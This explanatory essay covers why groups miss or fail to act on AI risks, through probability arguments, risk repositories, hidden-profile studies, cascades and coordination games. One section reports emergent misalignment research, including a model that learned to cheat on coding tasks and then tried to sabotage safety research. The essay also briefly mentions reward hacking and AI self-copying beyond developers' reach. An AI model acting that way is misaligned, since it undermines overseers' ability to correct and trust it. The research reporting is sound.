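A sensible rule is to count two harms as different when they call for different precautions. For example, a chatbot that leaks medical records calls for much the same precautions as one that leaks bank records, but different precautions from one that talks patients out of seeing a doctor.

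### Misses that matter

A missed consequence may be trivial. Suppose that two of the 50 consequences would be catastrophic. If the group again has a 5% chance of missing each one, it has just under a 10% chance of missing at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.95²). People probably think harder about catastrophes than about nuisances, which would lower the figure, but catastrophes also have fewer precedents to remind anyone of them, which could raise it. A 10% chance of overlooking a catastrophe is alarming, but it is much lower than the 92% chance of missing at least one of the 50 consequences. People who infer "disaster is certain" from "we always miss something" confuse these two probabilities.

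A group can also be safe from a harm that it never listed. A fuse cuts the current in an overload even if the appliance that caused it was invented after the fuse was fitted. An AI system with no connection to the internet cannot attack distant computers, even by methods that its developers never imagined. If a safeguard blocks nine in ten harms, whether or not anyone has thought of them, there is a 22% chance that at least one harm is neither foreseen by the group nor blocked by the safeguard.

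A fuse does not prevent gas leaks, though, and the disconnected AI system can still give its operator bad advice or persuade her to connect it. People choose safeguards with certain dangers in mind, so the harms a safeguard does not cover may well be the ones nobody considered when choosing it.

### Believing that the list is incomplete

A safety team may stand by every part of its report and also admit that it has probably overlooked something. The logician David Makinson described a similar puzzle in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains errors, as books of its kind always do. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

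Much of the puzzle disappears if beliefs come in degrees. If the book contains 300 statements, the author is 99% sure of each, and errors are independent, she should be 95% sure that at least one is false. Similarly, a team can be 95% sure that it has missed nothing in each of 50 areas and still expect to have missed something. It cannot conclude from these 50 confident judgments that the whole report is complete. A company makes that mistake if it approves an AI system simply because each department has approved its own part.

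The author has one advantage over the safety team. A reader can look for her errors by checking the printed text line by line, but can't find the team's omissions this way because they aren't in the text.

Standard decision theory has trouble with omissions because it starts from a complete list of possibilities. A person gives each one a probability and uses evidence to rule some of them out. Unawareness does not fit this model, because a possibility nobody has thought of is not on the list.

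*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) presents a theory of how beliefs should change when the list of possible outcomes grows. The old outcomes lose some probability to the new one but keep their proportions to one another. Suppose a hospital gives its AI scheduling system a 60% chance of working smoothly, a 30% chance of making minor errors and a 10% chance of breaking down. It then hears of an outcome it had never considered, in which patients learn to trick the system into giving them earlier appointments. If the hospital gives this outcome a probability of 20%, the others shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, which are still in the ratio 6:3:1.

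The theory doesn't determine the 20%, so the hospital has to choose it. The fixed proportions are also doubtful when a discovery is relevant to the old possibilities. If patients can trick the system, perhaps hackers can crash it, and a breakdown should become more likely relative to smooth operation.

Reverse Bayesianism applies once the surprise has happened. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, model people who anticipate surprises. A decision-maker can assign a probability to discovering a consequence she cannot yet imagine, and can put a value on it even though it may not exist. Companies do something similar when they keep a reserve for contingencies they have not named.

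In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) examine the puzzle of how anyone could choose that probability sensibly. People have no control over what they are unaware of, and each discovery surprises them, but they apparently learn to recognize the situations in which surprises are likely. A hiker expects more surprises in a country she has never visited than on the path behind her house, though she could not list them in either place. By the same reasoning, a developer should expect more missed consequences from a new way of training AI than from a slightly larger version of last year's model.

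### Estimating what is missing

When two teams have made separate lists, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of what both left out. Suppose that one team lists 40 risks of an AI system, another lists 30, and 20 risks appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 50. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, which is half. If it also found half of the risks that the first team missed, then its own 30 are half of the total, and the total is 60. So about ten risks have escaped both teams. The formula is

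*estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60*.

Biologists count fish this way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

The method works only if the teams find risks independently and all the risks are about equally hard to find. Suppose there are 60 ordinary risks and another 40 so hard to think of that neither team finds any. The teams' lists would be the same as if those 40 didn't exist, so the estimate would still be 60. But the true total would be 100, and the teams would have missed 50 risks instead of ten. The estimate is too low whenever both teams find the easy risks and overlook the same hard ones.

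The estimate can also be too high. If one team consists of engineers and the other of lawyers, their lists may share only five risks, and the formula then gives a total of 240. The estimate also depends on which entries are judged to describe the same risk. If a stricter reader accepts 15 matches instead of 20, it rises from 60 to 80.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who both foresaw machines more intelligent than people, also found a way to estimate how much remains unseen. They had worked together on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations to give the approximate chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a register contains 200 reports of AI accidents, and 12 kinds of accident appear only once, the next report has about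 a 6% chance of describing a new kind (12 ÷ 200).

This works because a report picked at random from the 200 can be treated as the latest to arrive. It would have been a surprise only if none of the other 199 described the same kind of accident, which is true of 12 of the 200.

The estimate assumes that the reports are independent random draws from a pool that does not change. Reports of AI accidents don't fit this assumption well, because new systems arrive every year and publicity about one accident prompts people to report similar ones. The 6% is also a share of future reports, not a number of kinds of accident, so it could come from one fairly common kind or a hundred rare ones. A register of past accidents also gives no warning of a harm that can happen only once, such as a permanent loss of control over AI.

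### Missed harms and ignored harms

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate what their actions will do. One is that they may lack the knowledge. A second is that they may make an error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. A third is that they may want an immediate result so badly that they do not look beyond it, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A fourth is that their basic values may demand an action regardless of its consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, which required hard work and self-denial and so produced the wealth that undermined self-denial.

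Merton's fifth reason was that a public prediction can change what happens. Karl Marx predicted that workers would grow steadily poorer under capitalism. Merton thought that socialist preaching based on that prediction helped workers organize, and that their unions slowed the process Marx had described.

Only some of these are failures of imagination. Wanting an immediate result is especially important for the arithmetic because it can cause several misses together. A company rushing to launch a product may skip a review that would have caught a dozen unrelated harms, and so miss all of them.

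Merton's title has the word "unanticipated", but later writers have mostly preferred "unintended". Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, object that this confuses two different things. People often anticipate a consequence they do not intend. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness and tells the patient not to drive.

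Parvin and Pollock illustrate their objection with a conversation assembled from several real ones. An enthusiast for "smart cities" wants a central computer to clear traffic for ambulances. A feminist scholar replies that the system would make mass surveillance possible, that a single hack could spread across the whole city, and that patients would still face a long wait at the hospital. "Sure," he says. "There are always unintended consequences." He treats the matter as closed, although she has just foreseen these consequences. Parvin and Pollock also draw on the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who argued that policymakers often know a measure may do harm and adopt it anyway.

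People can use the claim that they always miss something as the same kind of excuse. A company that ignored a warning would rather say that nobody could have known. Harm that nobody wanted is evidence of a missed consequence only if nobody warned of it. Reward hacking is not such evidence, because Amodei and colleagues described it in 2016. Parvin and Pollock's conversation cannot show how common the excuse is, but wherever people use it, the record of "unintended consequences" makes human foresight look worse than it was.

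### What published lists of AI risks leave out

Lists of AI's risks provide more direct evidence. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines the risks from many published frameworks into one database. The March 2026 version draws on 74 documents and contains 1,725 entries, most of them sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The frameworks cover eight of the 24 subdomains on average and range from one to 20, so none covers everything that the others found.

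When the database first appeared in 2024, the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains then listed, and the most comprehensive covered 70%, according to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In the 2026 version, the most comprehensive framework covers 83%, but the average is still a third.

A gap in a framework doesn't always mean that its writer failed to foresee the risk. Someone who writes about the risks of language models may know that data centers use a great deal of energy, but leave it out as a separate subject. The figures are better evidence of what a reader who relies on one list would miss. A company that used the average framework as its checklist would miss two-thirds of the subdomains.

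Different groups of experts also evidently tend to leave out the same subjects. More than three-quarters of the documents discuss the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7% discuss risks from many AI systems interacting, and only two documents discuss the welfare of AI systems. If every framework had an independent one-in-three chance of covering each subdomain, each subdomain would appear in about 25 documents, and one that appeared in only two would be very unlikely. When experts share omissions in this way, comparing two lists gives too low an estimate. The database came close to having no entry on AI welfare, and it cannot include subjects that all 74 documents omit. It also excludes documents in languages other than English.

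The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to check which risk subdomains appear in a large collection of AI governance documents. Power centralization, meaning the concentration of AI's power and benefits in a few hands, was one of the five that the fewest documents covered. Officials may still have thought of it but left it out because they considered it someone else's responsibility or expected to be among those who held the power.

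### People and AI agents listing risks

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with 42 experts and 42 laypeople at listing systemic risks, those that could spread through a whole society. The study covered four products at different stages of development: a companion chatbot, a talking toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imaginary app for arranging assisted dying.

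Everyone used a brainstorming method called the Futures Wheel. Participants name a product's immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and then a third round that follows from the second. The researchers gave six AI agents different attitudes, from alarmed to enthusiastic, and ran the exercise 30 times for each product.

The agents' consequences amounted to 27 to 47 distinct risks per product. Without help from AI, the experts listed 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. Experts who could ask an AI for suggestions listed 23 to 32. Specialists who rated the risks without knowing their source judged that the agents' risks were more often systemic, but that the risks people had listed were more likely to happen.

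A long list can still have large gaps. New items stopped appearing after the researchers had run the agents about 20 times, which would normally suggest that the list was almost complete. Seven senior specialists then reviewed 85 of the agents' risks for the toy, the griefbot and the app, and added 19 more. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being harmed and no school or police officer ever heard of it. Another worried that the app might steer women toward assisted dying where they had little access to health care.

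The specialists also mentioned the electronic waste from discarded toys, while the agents had listed no environmental risks for any of the products. Environmental effects were almost entirely absent from the output of all three language models that Fröhling and colleagues tried, so the cause was not one faulty model. Environmental harm is also among the five subdomains that governance documents cover least. When similar models are run many times, their answers begin to repeat, no matter how many consequences are still missing.

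The experts and laypeople also missed some risks, and they listed no political or economic ones. They missed different risks than the agents did, so a combined list covers more than either list alone. Nobody can say what share of all the risks the combined list covers, especially for an app that does not exist.

### A result that safety researchers did not expect

The discovery of emergent misalignment shows that a whole field can miss something. Emergent misalignment occurs when an AI model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. Owain Evans, who directs the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When they asked whom it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading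 Nazis.

Evans discussed the results on the podcast AXRP (2025). The model gave seriously misaligned answers about 20% of the time on questions the researchers picked because they often drew such answers, and about 6% of the time on a set fixed in advance. Before the extra training, it had given almost none in thousands of attempts. Training on the same tasks with secure code had little or no such effect.

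The researchers report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, as far as they know, nobody had predicted this type of behavior. The AI and safety researchers they surveyed before releasing the results did not expect those results either. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* treats the survey's outcome as a sign that experts poorly understand how language models generalize from their training.

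The survey is weaker evidence of unawareness than the lack of any earlier prediction. Evans calls it a little survey in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Also, people who consider an outcome and call it unlikely are aware of it. Evans knows of no theory or argument that implied the result, and he told AXRP that it would not have been hard to discover sooner.

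Whether the field missed this consequence also depends on how finely we distinguish harms. Emergent misalignment falls under Wiener's general warning about machines that pursue the wrong goals. But that warning would not have led anyone to check a model's answers about the Nazis after training it to write unsafe code. If harms count as different when they call for different precautions, the field did miss emergent misalignment.

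The effect also appears outside artificial experiments. Evans told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Anthropic repeated the work under conditions closer to the company's normal training, where a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then tried to sabotage safety research. Anthropic also trains some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure what they can do. Some of those models had malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended and did not know about while its staff were using them.

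Researchers disagree about how stable emergent misalignment is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* calls it robust and finds that models learn general bad behavior more easily than narrow bad behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because of the sample answers' lengths. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign models repeatedly. Both papers confirm that emergent misalignment exists, so the surprise was about a real effect, though the damage may be easier to undo than people first feared.

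A missed consequence can also be welcome. Some safety researchers, including the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw good news in the discovery, because the effects of a little training in good behavior might spread just as widely. Evans is wary of relying on that, since models often generalize in ways nobody expected.

### Preparing for what nobody listed

Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by testing a model and looking at what it did. Andrews likewise recommends observing and testing new technologies early, to supplement predictions of their effects. He cites a hospital's computerized system for doctors' orders that was meant to reduce medical errors, but after its introduction more patients died. A hospital that tracks its overall death rate can notice such a change without having imagined the cause. Monitoring for missed consequences therefore has to include general signs of trouble,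 such as deaths, outages and complaints, as well as the risks on the list.

Noticing a problem helps only if someone can still fix it. A hospital can keep its paper forms, and staff who know how to use them, until the new system has proved reliable. An AI company can release a model to a few users first and keep the previous version running. Fixing problems becomes harder as people come to depend on a technology, which scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. If early monitoring let the group in the original example correct four out of five missed consequences before they did serious harm, an average of 0.5 would remain uncorrected instead of 2.5.

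The argument that people always miss something gives no reason to stop trying to foresee AI's consequences. If the group in the example halves its chance of missing each one, from 5% to 2.5%, it also halves the average number it misses, even though its chance of missing at least one falls only from 92% to 72%. The group can then prepare for every harm it foresees.

The argument also does not justify halting AI development by default. A halt would have many consequences for medicine, the economy and relations between rival states, and people would probably fail to foresee some of them. Particular dangers may still be a good reason to stop, as may the prospect of an irreversible step, such as releasing a system able to copy itself beyond its developers' reach.

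## How foresight held by separate people is pooled or lost

People who foresee different dangers from AI can warn one another, and people who misjudge the same danger in different ways can correct one another. A group can therefore foresee more than any of its members. But members pool what they know by talking, voting and watching one another, and each of these methods can also lose some of what they foresaw.

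### Why a group can outdo its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem, a result about how often a majority vote is correct. Suppose three officials vote independently on whether an AI system is dangerous, and each has a two-thirds chance of being right. All three are right with probability 8/27, and exactly two are right with probability 12/27. The majority is right 20 times in 27, or 74% of the time, compared with 67% for a single official. With 11 officials the figure rises to 88%, and with 101 it exceeds 99.9%.

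The theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be above one half. If each official were right only a third of the time, a majority vote would be right 26% of the time with three officials and 12% with 11. The votes must also be independent, meaning that whether one official is right does not change the chance that another is.

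Real votes are rarely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that although a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, the same evidence can still influence them all. Officials who have read the same misleading safety report will tend to be wrong together. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of cases and misleading in the rest, and each official is right 70% of the time when it is sound but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. One official is then right 66% of the time overall, which is still close to 70%. But no number of officials can raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading. The entry therefore rejects Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group is practically infallible, though it defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be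 more reliable.

People who forecast AI read many of the same papers and watch the same test scores, which may help explain why taking the median did not correct the 2022 tournament's errors about AI. One way to deal with this is to track who relied on whom, as *SAVE 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes for a worldwide register of human and AI forecasts.

When forecasts are numbers, an exact identity links the crowd's error to its members' errors:

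*crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity*

The crowd's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, and diversity is the average squared distance between each member's forecast and the crowd's. Suppose three people predict when a technology will arrive, and it arrives in ten years.

| Forecast (years) | Squared error | Squared distance from the average forecast |
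|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 16 | 25 |
| **Average: 9** | **15** | **14** |

The average forecast is off by one year, so its squared error is 1, which equals 15 − 14. The identity holds because each person's error is the distance from their forecast to the average, plus the average's own error. Squaring this sum produces a term that multiplies the two parts, and that term averages to zero across the group because the distances above and below the average cancel.

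Unlike the jury theorem, the identity does not require independence, but it does not guarantee that the crowd is accurate. If all three people had named dates nine years later (14, 17 and 23), their diversity would still be 14, but the average individual squared error would be 78 and the crowd's would be 64. The crowd would be off by eight years, while the closest of the three people would be off by only four.

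The economist Scott Page calls the identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem and uses it to argue for diverse groups. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) cautions that a more diverse group is sure to be more accurate than another only if the members of both groups are equally accurate on average. If a fourth person joins the original three and predicts 49 years, diversity rises from 14 to 310.5, but the average individual squared error rises more, from 15 to 391.5, so the crowd's squared error rises from 1 to 81. A group that wants better forecasts should therefore look for people who are well informed in different ways.

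### The fact that only one person knows

Voting and averaging combine people's conclusions but not the facts behind them. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. They all know the same two pieces of evidence against him, and each knows one piece in his favor that the others have not seen. Everyone counts two against one and would vote guilty, but together they have three pieces of evidence for innocence and two for guilt. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Discussion can reveal the right answer if people mention what they alone know.

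Groups mostly do not pool the information their members hold separately. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attributes that other students had rated as attractive, and B and C had four each. When everyone read the full descriptions, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, every student saw all of A's faults but only two of A's eight attractive attributes, and each student saw a different two. The four students still had the complete description between them, and the researchers had warned them that their sheets might differ, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

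Discussion strengthened the bias. Where the sheets favored B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Students then remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but had learned little about the winner's faults. Seven of the 38 groups chose A, but each already had at least two members who preferred A before the discussion.

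Stasser and Titus give two reasons for this. People argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact that four people know has four chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact known to one. At a meeting about releasing an AI model, everyone will have seen the test scores, but perhaps only one engineer will know that the monitoring software failed last week.

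*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined the results of 65 hidden profile studies. Groups discussed far more common than unique information, according to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on pooling information among AI agents. They were also eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. In the meta-analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the unique information came out, but at only 0.25 with the share of the discussion spent on it, as reported in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). Whether a fact comes up at all seems to matter more than how long the group discusses it.

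Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would fail even if their members shared every fact, because people who have already made a choice judge new facts by whether they support that choice.

An obvious remedy is to share facts before preferences. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups that did so solved the problem, compared with 7% of groups that started with preferences, so most groups failed even when facts came first. People also do not naturally choose the better order. Of the 17 discussions that Nicholson and colleagues transcribed, 14 began with a request for everyone's choice.

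Nicholson and colleagues tried a different remedy, based on the premortem. They had 56 groups of students choose a president for a new university campus, imagine that the appointment had gone badly, and list the reasons. Of the 25 groups that had chosen wrongly, 11 switched to the best candidate. But of the 31 that had chosen correctly, 18 switched to a worse one, so the number of correct groups fell from 31 to 24. Nicholson and colleagues conclude from this study and a second one that the exercise helps, but imagining failure can evidently also lead a group to abandon a good decision.

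A group can also appoint a devil's advocate to attack the option it favors. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that this improved decisions but caused more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. A devil's advocate may also help less when the best option is better hidden.

Groups of AI agents have the same weakness. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 hidden profile problems to groups of agents built on 15 models of the 2025 generation. In one problem, the agents choose a place of refuge. They all know that the hotels across the bridge are ready, but only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Across the 65 problems, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On three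 of the problems, human groups were right 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

Adding agents did not help. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. On a sample of 18 problems, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93% when the researchers made every agent begin by stating everything it knew. A milder rule raised it to 80%. Under that rule, each agent offered one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the favored option, then summarized the evidence before voting. More capable models may not solve the problem on their own, since neither a model's size nor its individual reasoning reliably predicted how well it pooled information.

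Both rules work partly because someone has already written the relevant facts on a short list. A real specialist knows thousands of facts, cannot recite them all, and often does not know which of them her colleagues lack.

### Copying the people who went first

People also learn by watching what others do. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people can repeat one another's mistakes. They called this an informational cascade.

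Suppose companies decide one after another whether an AI product is safe to adopt. Before any testing, the product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each company runs its own test, which is right two times in three. Each company also sees earlier companies' decisions but not their test results, and it follows its own test when the evidence is evenly balanced.

1. The first company does what its test suggests.
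2. The second company can infer the first one's test result from its decision. If its own result agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced, so it follows its own test.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them whatever its own test finds, because two results outweigh one.
4. The fourth company knows that the third would have made that choice anyway. It learns nothing from it and is in the same position as the third was, so it copies too, as does everyone after it.
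5. If the first two made different choices, their results cancel and the next two companies start afresh.

Both companies in a pair are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and they split with probability 4/9. After a split, the next pair faces the same odds, so a correct cascade is four times as likely as a wrong one. The group therefore settles on the wrong choice one time in five, however large it is. By the time ten companies have chosen, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun, after which further tests no longer affect the choice. A million companies deciding this way are right 80% of the time, only slightly more often than five companies voting in secret, which would be right 79% of the time.

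Experiments confirm that people copy others over their own information, though less than the model predicts. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), the economists Anderson and Holt paid people to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses leaned one way. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments and found that people usually stuck to their own information even when copying would have earned them more. This gives the people who guess later more to learn from.

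A committee can avoid a cascade by having its members write down their judgments before they hear anyone else's. Companies can avoid one by publishing their test results as well as their decisions, so that the hundredth company can consult 99 results. But a company cannot hide the release of an AI model from its rivals until they have made their own decisions, and it may have commercial reasons to keep its tests private. Independent judgments also don't correct a flaw that all the tests share.

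A wrong cascade is easy to break because the public evidence behind it amounts to two test results, however many companies have joined. Two published results of the same quality that point the other way would balance that evidence. But a thousand companies making the same choice look like a thousand confirmations, so nobody has much reason to pay for another test.

### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

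Even a group whose members have shared every fact and judged it independently can fall into the discursive dilemma, as List's air pollution experts did. Suppose three officials agree that they must act if both powerful AI is near and safeguards will not hold, and need not act otherwise.

| | Powerful AI is near | Safeguards will not hold | So we must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
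| Official 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Official 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The minutes of this meeting would record that the committee expects powerful AI soon, expects the safeguards to fail, and sees no need to act, even though no one in the room holds all three views.

Larger groups can be more prone to the problem. Suppose both premises are true, and each official has an independent two-thirds chance of recognizing each of them. On average, two-thirds of the officials accept each premise, but only four-ninths, less than half, accept both. In a parliament of several hundred people, the majority would almost certainly accept each premise but wrongly reject the conclusion about what to do. By Condorcet's reasoning, both results become more likely as the group grows.

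The group can avoid this by voting only on the premises. Three officials of the same ability then recognize a real danger 55% of the time, compared with 42% if they vote directly on whether to act. But when only one of the premises is true, they wrongly decide to act 19% of the time, compared with 13% if they vote directly. Which procedure is better depends on whether a missed danger or a needless precaution does more harm.

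Voting on premises also gives officials a reason to misreport what they think. Official 2 believes powerful AI is near but opposes acting, because she trusts the safeguards. If she votes against the first premise, it fails and the committee does nothing. The minutes then record that the committee does not expect powerful AI soon, although two of its three members do.

### Knowing without knowing that others know

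Even if everyone recognizes a danger, people may hold back because they are unsure what others know. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that even slight uncertainty of this kind can be enough to stop them from acting.

In an AI version of his game, two companies must each pause or continue their work. There is a 20% chance of a danger that only Company 1 can detect. If the danger is real and both companies pause, each gains 1 point. A company that pauses alone loses 2 points, because its rival overtakes it. A company that continues loses nothing. If there is no danger, continuing is always better.

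When Company 1 detects the danger, its computer automatically emails Company 2. Company 2's computer confirms receipt, Company 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. On average the computers send 100 messages. Each company then decides, knowing only how many messages its own computer has sent.

1. If Company 2 has received no email, there is almost certainly no danger, and Company 1 is continuing. Company 2 therefore continues.
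2. Suppose Company 1 has sent its first email but received no confirmation. Either the email got lost, which had a 1% chance of happening, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. So it is slightly more likely than not (50.25%) that Company 2 never heard and is continuing. If Company 1 pauses, it has at least a 50.25% chance of losing 2 points and at most a 49.75% chance of gaining 1, for an average loss of about half a point. Company 1 therefore continues.
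3. Suppose Company 2 has received the email and confirmed it but heard nothing more. Its confirmation probably got lost, by the same slight margin. In that case Company 1 is in the position just described and is continuing, so Company 2 continues too.
4. The argument repeats for every later message. A company whose computer has sent 50 messages still thinks it slightly more likely than not that its last one got lost, and that the other company is therefore continuing.

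Both companies know of the danger, and each knows that the other knows. After a long exchange, this can extend to dozens of levels of "knows that the other knows." Neither company pauses, because they never reach common knowledge, which requires infinitely many such levels.

Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that a real person whose screen showed 17 messages would hold back. Few people reason through 17 steps, and those who do may doubt that the other side has. The game is therefore weaker evidence that private messages always fail than that they are a poor basis for risky joint action. The result also depends on the payoffs. If a company that paused alone lost only half a point, a single email could be enough to coordinate a pause. Compensating whoever pauses first would therefore help, though someone would have to pay for it.

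The simpler remedy is to announce the danger where everyone can see everyone else hear it, like the student who says aloud that the instructor will be late. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people recognize at once that an event is public, without working through an endless chain of who knows what.

Pinker had tested the idea with Thomas, DeScioli and Haque in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Participants played a butcher or a baker, who could work alone for a safe profit or try to work together for a larger one, earned only if both tried. They tried to work together more often when a loudspeaker announced the opportunity than when a messenger told each of them privately, even if the messenger added that the other knew.

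Open letters about AI can make their signers' views widely known. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

A public announcement makes it common knowledge that people heard a warning, but they may still disbelieve it or doubt that others will act. People also have reasons to avoid common knowledge. Pinker explains hints and euphemisms this way, since a hint lets both sides pretend nobody said anything. An engineer who raises a danger by asking her manager whether he is "comfortable with the timeline" protects herself and lets him carry on as if he had not heard. Rulers prevent common knowledge on a larger scale when they suppress warnings that everyone already believes.

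### Misjudging what other people think

The companies in the email game are uncertain about each other but believe nothing false. People in real groups are often mistaken about what other members think, and psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance when many people share the same mistake.

*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) asked 6,119 American adults what share of the country supported each of four climate policies, including a carbon tax and the Green New Deal, and compared their guesses with polls from the same year that used the same wording. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported each policy, but the average guesses were between 37% and 43%. The gap was largest for building wind and solar plants on public land, which 80% supported, compared with an average guess of 43%. People also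 guessed, on average, that 43% of Americans worried about climate change, when two-thirds did.

The guesses cluster at 50%, presumably because many people who had no idea chose that number, but this doesn't explain why the average was below half. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of respondents guessed too low. People were no better at judging their own state than the whole country. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but Democrats also thought that supporters were a minority. Preliminary evidence links larger errors to conservative surroundings and conservative news outlets.

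In a Princeton University article (2022), Sparkman explains that people who support a policy but think most others do not will conclude that there is little more they can do in a democracy. They may also keep quiet, which leaves everyone else with the same impression. The survey measured the mistaken beliefs but not their effects, so it does not show how much these beliefs have delayed climate policy.

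Engineers who each worry privately about an AI product may take their colleagues' silence for confidence. A survey could detect this by asking people whether they support a measure, such as mandatory safety testing, and how many others they think support it. A few vocal people could also make a worry seem more common than it is.

Publishing how many people actually hold a view costs little and can change behavior. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where by custom a husband had the final word on whether his wife took a job. The great majority privately approved of women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. After the researchers told some of them the true figure, those men were more willing to help their wives look for work, and months later their wives were more likely to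 have applied and interviewed for jobs.

Each of those husbands could act on the news by himself. But an American who learns that two-thirds of the country wants a carbon tax cannot enact one alone, and an engineer who learns that most of her colleagues would support a delay still needs the company to agree.

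## Why groups that see a danger still fail to avoid it

A company may not slow down even if its entire staff want to, because its rivals might carry on. Harm can therefore occur even when the danger is common knowledge. How hard it is to avoid depends largely on whether each company would slow down if it were sure the others would.

### Two games with different remedies

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, both foresee that racing could end in disaster. Without knowing the other's choice, each chooses to slow down or race. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better. The payoffs already account for the risk of disaster. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma.

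| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 1, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

In an assurance game, the only difference can be that a developer that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because it expects a hastily built AI system to harm it too.

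| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should slow if *p* is above one half. Two developers who distrust each other can still both race, even though each would rather slow down if the other did.

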